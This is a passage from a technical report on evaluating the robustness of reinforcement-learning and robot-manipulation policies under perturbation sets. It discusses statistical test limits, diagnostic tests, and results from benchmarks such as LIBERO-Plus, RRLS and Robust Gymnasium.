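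They calculate this limit separately for each level of sensor and motor noise, and a tester can do the same for each set. But with twenty sets, the chance that at least one of twenty independent 95% limits is wrong can be as high as 64%. Dividing the allowed error by twenty fixes this, but requires 117 failure-free runs per set instead of 59. The limit applies only to randomly drawn contexts, so the calculation must exclude any contexts found by a search.

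### Wrong sets and changing contexts

Operators make mistakes, so the test should include sets that leave out the true context. Xie and colleagues moved every parameter out of its range at once and reported the average return. Moving one parameter at a time would show which errors the policy can correct. The test should report the worst-case return as well as the average. Sets that contain the true context but are much too wide are also useful, since they show how much return the policy loses when the operator is overcautious.

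Contexts can also change during a run. Xie and colleagues redrew them from the set given to the policy. A harder test would move them outside that set, either gradually or just after the policy has identified the old values. The timing of the changes needs to vary too. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu and colleagues disturbed the observations of a simulated four-legged robot every 50 or every 100 steps, and the more frequent disturbance reduced the reward more.

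### Finding out why a policy fails

Four further tests help to explain a score.

| Test | Warning sign | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Give the policy a false set | It behaves the same | It ignores its set |
| Compare the inferred set's width with its true error | The width is small and the error large | The set has shrunk without evidence |
| | The width is large and the error small | The policy is more cautious than it needs to be |
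| Train a specialist on one set | The specialist does much better | Shared training has neglected that set |
| | Both do badly | The set is very hard or impossible |
| Train with domain randomization | Its worst case is just as good | The robust objective adds little on these sets |

For the false-set test, the tester could give the arm a small peg and a description that allows large ones. The arm should go to the far box. The description has to be false about something the policy can't identify before it acts, because SIRSA should stop relying on a false step size after a few movements. The true and false descriptions also have to require different behavior, because otherwise a policy that behaves the same under both is correct.

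A model can seem robust to reworded instructions because it ignores them. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for robots that follow written instructions, found that rewording the instruction did comparatively little harm. When the instruction was left blank, a model called OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on a group of tasks that involve picking up objects. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, because the robot usually went on picking up the original one.

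A policy that ignores its set would also seem robust to wrong sets. This may be a problem for SIRSA, whose return fell slowly when Xie and colleagues gave it misspecified sets. Identification could plausibly explain this, but the version in the paper's appendix, which discards the operator's set after one step, would show the same pattern. Giving the policy a false peg size would help distinguish the two explanations.

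The tester should record the inferred set's width and error for each parameter, just before the decision that depends on them. Plotting width against error over many runs would make it obvious when a set has shrunk without evidence. In the earlier example, the set shrank to 0.07 on either side of 17, but the estimate would be off by 1.5 on average.

Training a specialist for each of twenty sets, with ten seeds each, takes 200 runs, so a study may have to limit specialists to three or four sets, such as the narrowest, the widest and the one where the shared policy scores lowest. A specialist trained for as many steps as the shared policy spends far more of them on its own set, which makes it a demanding benchmark. If it scores lower than the shared policy on that set, its training probably went wrong.

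The domain randomization baseline should have the same inputs as the robust policy, including any memory and the description of the perturbation set. Otherwise the comparison can't separate the benefit of the extra information from the benefit of the robust objective.

### LIBERO-Plus

Fei and colleagues built LIBERO-Plus by altering LIBERO's 40 tabletop tasks. It contains 10,030 altered tasks covering seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates in percent for three existing models and for a version of the third that Fei and colleagues fine-tuned on more than 20,000 additional recordings:

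| Change | OpenVLA | $\pi_0$ | OpenVLA-OFT, mixed training | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original LIBERO) | 76.5 | 94.2 | 97.6 | not reported |
| Camera position | 0.8 | 13.8 | 55.6 | 92.8 |
| Robot's starting pose | 3.5 | 6.0 | 21.7 | 30.3 |
| Instruction | 23.0 | 58.8 | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Lighting | 8.1 | 85.0 | 92.7 | 94.9 |
| Background | 34.8 | 81.4 | 91.0 | 93.9 |
| Image noise | 15.2 | 79.0 | 78.6 | 89.3 |
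| Object layout | 28.5 | 68.9 | 68.7 | 77.6 |
| All altered tasks | 15.6 | 53.6 | 67.9 | 79.5 |

Near-perfect scores on the original tasks are little evidence of robustness, since a model that succeeds 94.2% of the time can drop to 6.0% when the arm starts in a different pose. Scores on the altered tasks somewhat exaggerate the fragility, because Fei and colleagues removed altered tasks that all or most models could solve.

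The last column also shows why it matters to hold out whole kinds of perturbation. The fine-tuning data covered six of the seven kinds and left out changes to the starting pose. Success with new starting poses rose by only 8.6 points, to 30.3%, which can't be seen from the overall figure of 79.5%. The gain of 37.2 points on camera position is weak evidence of broad robustness, because the training views differed from the test views by only 5 degrees.

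Fei and colleagues also applied changes in pairs, with 2,000 trials per pair. If each of two changes alone leaves 80% of the original successes, and their effects are independent, 64% should remain when both occur. OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than this kind of calculation predicted, so testing each kind of change separately can overestimate how well a policy handles combinations.

LIBERO-Plus does not cover motor errors or changes in physics, such as a heavier load. *RoboPRO* (2026), a newer benchmark for robot arms, notes that earlier suites leave out camera vibration and group different changes in language together. It also warns that a policy can have a high success rate and still be unsafe to deploy.

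### Suites for reinforcement learning

RRLS comes closest to the worst-case objective. It has six simulated control tasks and varies up to three masses or friction values in each, or applies forces to the robot's body. It then reports both the lowest and the average return over a grid. Zouitine and colleagues trained on the three-parameter sets in five of the tasks. Their scores set an ordinary algorithm, TD3, at 0 and M2TD3, which trains against the worst parameters it can find, at 1:

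| Method | Worst case | Average case |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |
| Pinto and colleagues' adversary | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Adversary that alters the actions | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Domain randomization had a better worst case than either adversary, although it optimizes only the average, so beating TD3 alone is weak evidence that a method is robust. M2TD3's lead is less certain than the averages suggest, because the results varied widely between seeds. On the humanoid standup task, Zouitine and colleagues report a spread of 3.32 around M2TD3's worst-case score of 1. RRLS does not test sensor errors, and its standard grid keeps the physics constant within each run. Its perturbation sets also need checking before use. For example, the hopper's torso mass ranges from 0.1 to 3.0, but the listed mass of the unmodified robot is 3.53, so the set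 excludes the standard hopper unless the table contains a misprint.

Robust Gymnasium covers far more kinds of disturbance. It includes random noise, fixed changes to the robot or its surroundings, and adversaries, one of which is a language model that reads the state and reward and outputs a false state for the agent. On a four-legged robot, the language model's attack did more harm than random noise from the same range. Gu and colleagues distinguish tests where the disturbance is also present during training from tests where it appears only afterward. The second type is more relevant to new sets. In those tests, the performance of PPO, a standard algorithm, fell especially quickly as noise increased. However, they usually score a policy by its performance in the original environment, and mention worst-case return and CVaR only as alternatives. Gu and colleagues do not test delays in sensing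 or control, according to Chen and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues' own suite, released in October 2026, adds such delays and includes 17 robust algorithms and 273 perturbation settings. Robust methods beat standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest shifts but by only 5.1 under the strongest. Methods did not reliably do best on the kind of shift they were designed for, which is a good reason to test every method on every kind. When several shifts occurred together, the best online method and the best offline method both fell below half their normal scores. In a drawer-opening task, two methods both scored 99.6%, but one stayed within its safety limits in 84% of episodes and the other in none.

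None of these four suites scores worst-case performance across a family of sets. RRLS reports worst-case performance on one set at a time, and the policy trains on that same set. LIBERO-Plus and RobustRLlib cover many kinds of perturbation, but their main scores are averages. Robust Gymnasium lets users build many disturbances but does not combine the results into a score across sets. The standard tests also do not give the policy a description of the set it faces.

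RRLS would probably be the easiest to extend, because its interface lets a tester set the physical parameters directly. Three centers and three widths for each of the hopper's three parameters would give 729 possible sets. Suppose a tester chose 20 of them, used a grid of ten values per parameter, and ran the policy once for 1,000 steps in each environment. This would take 20 million steps, four times as many as Zouitine and colleagues used for training. Five values per parameter would reduce the total to 2.5 million, and some of the steps saved could be used to search around the worst contexts on the grid.
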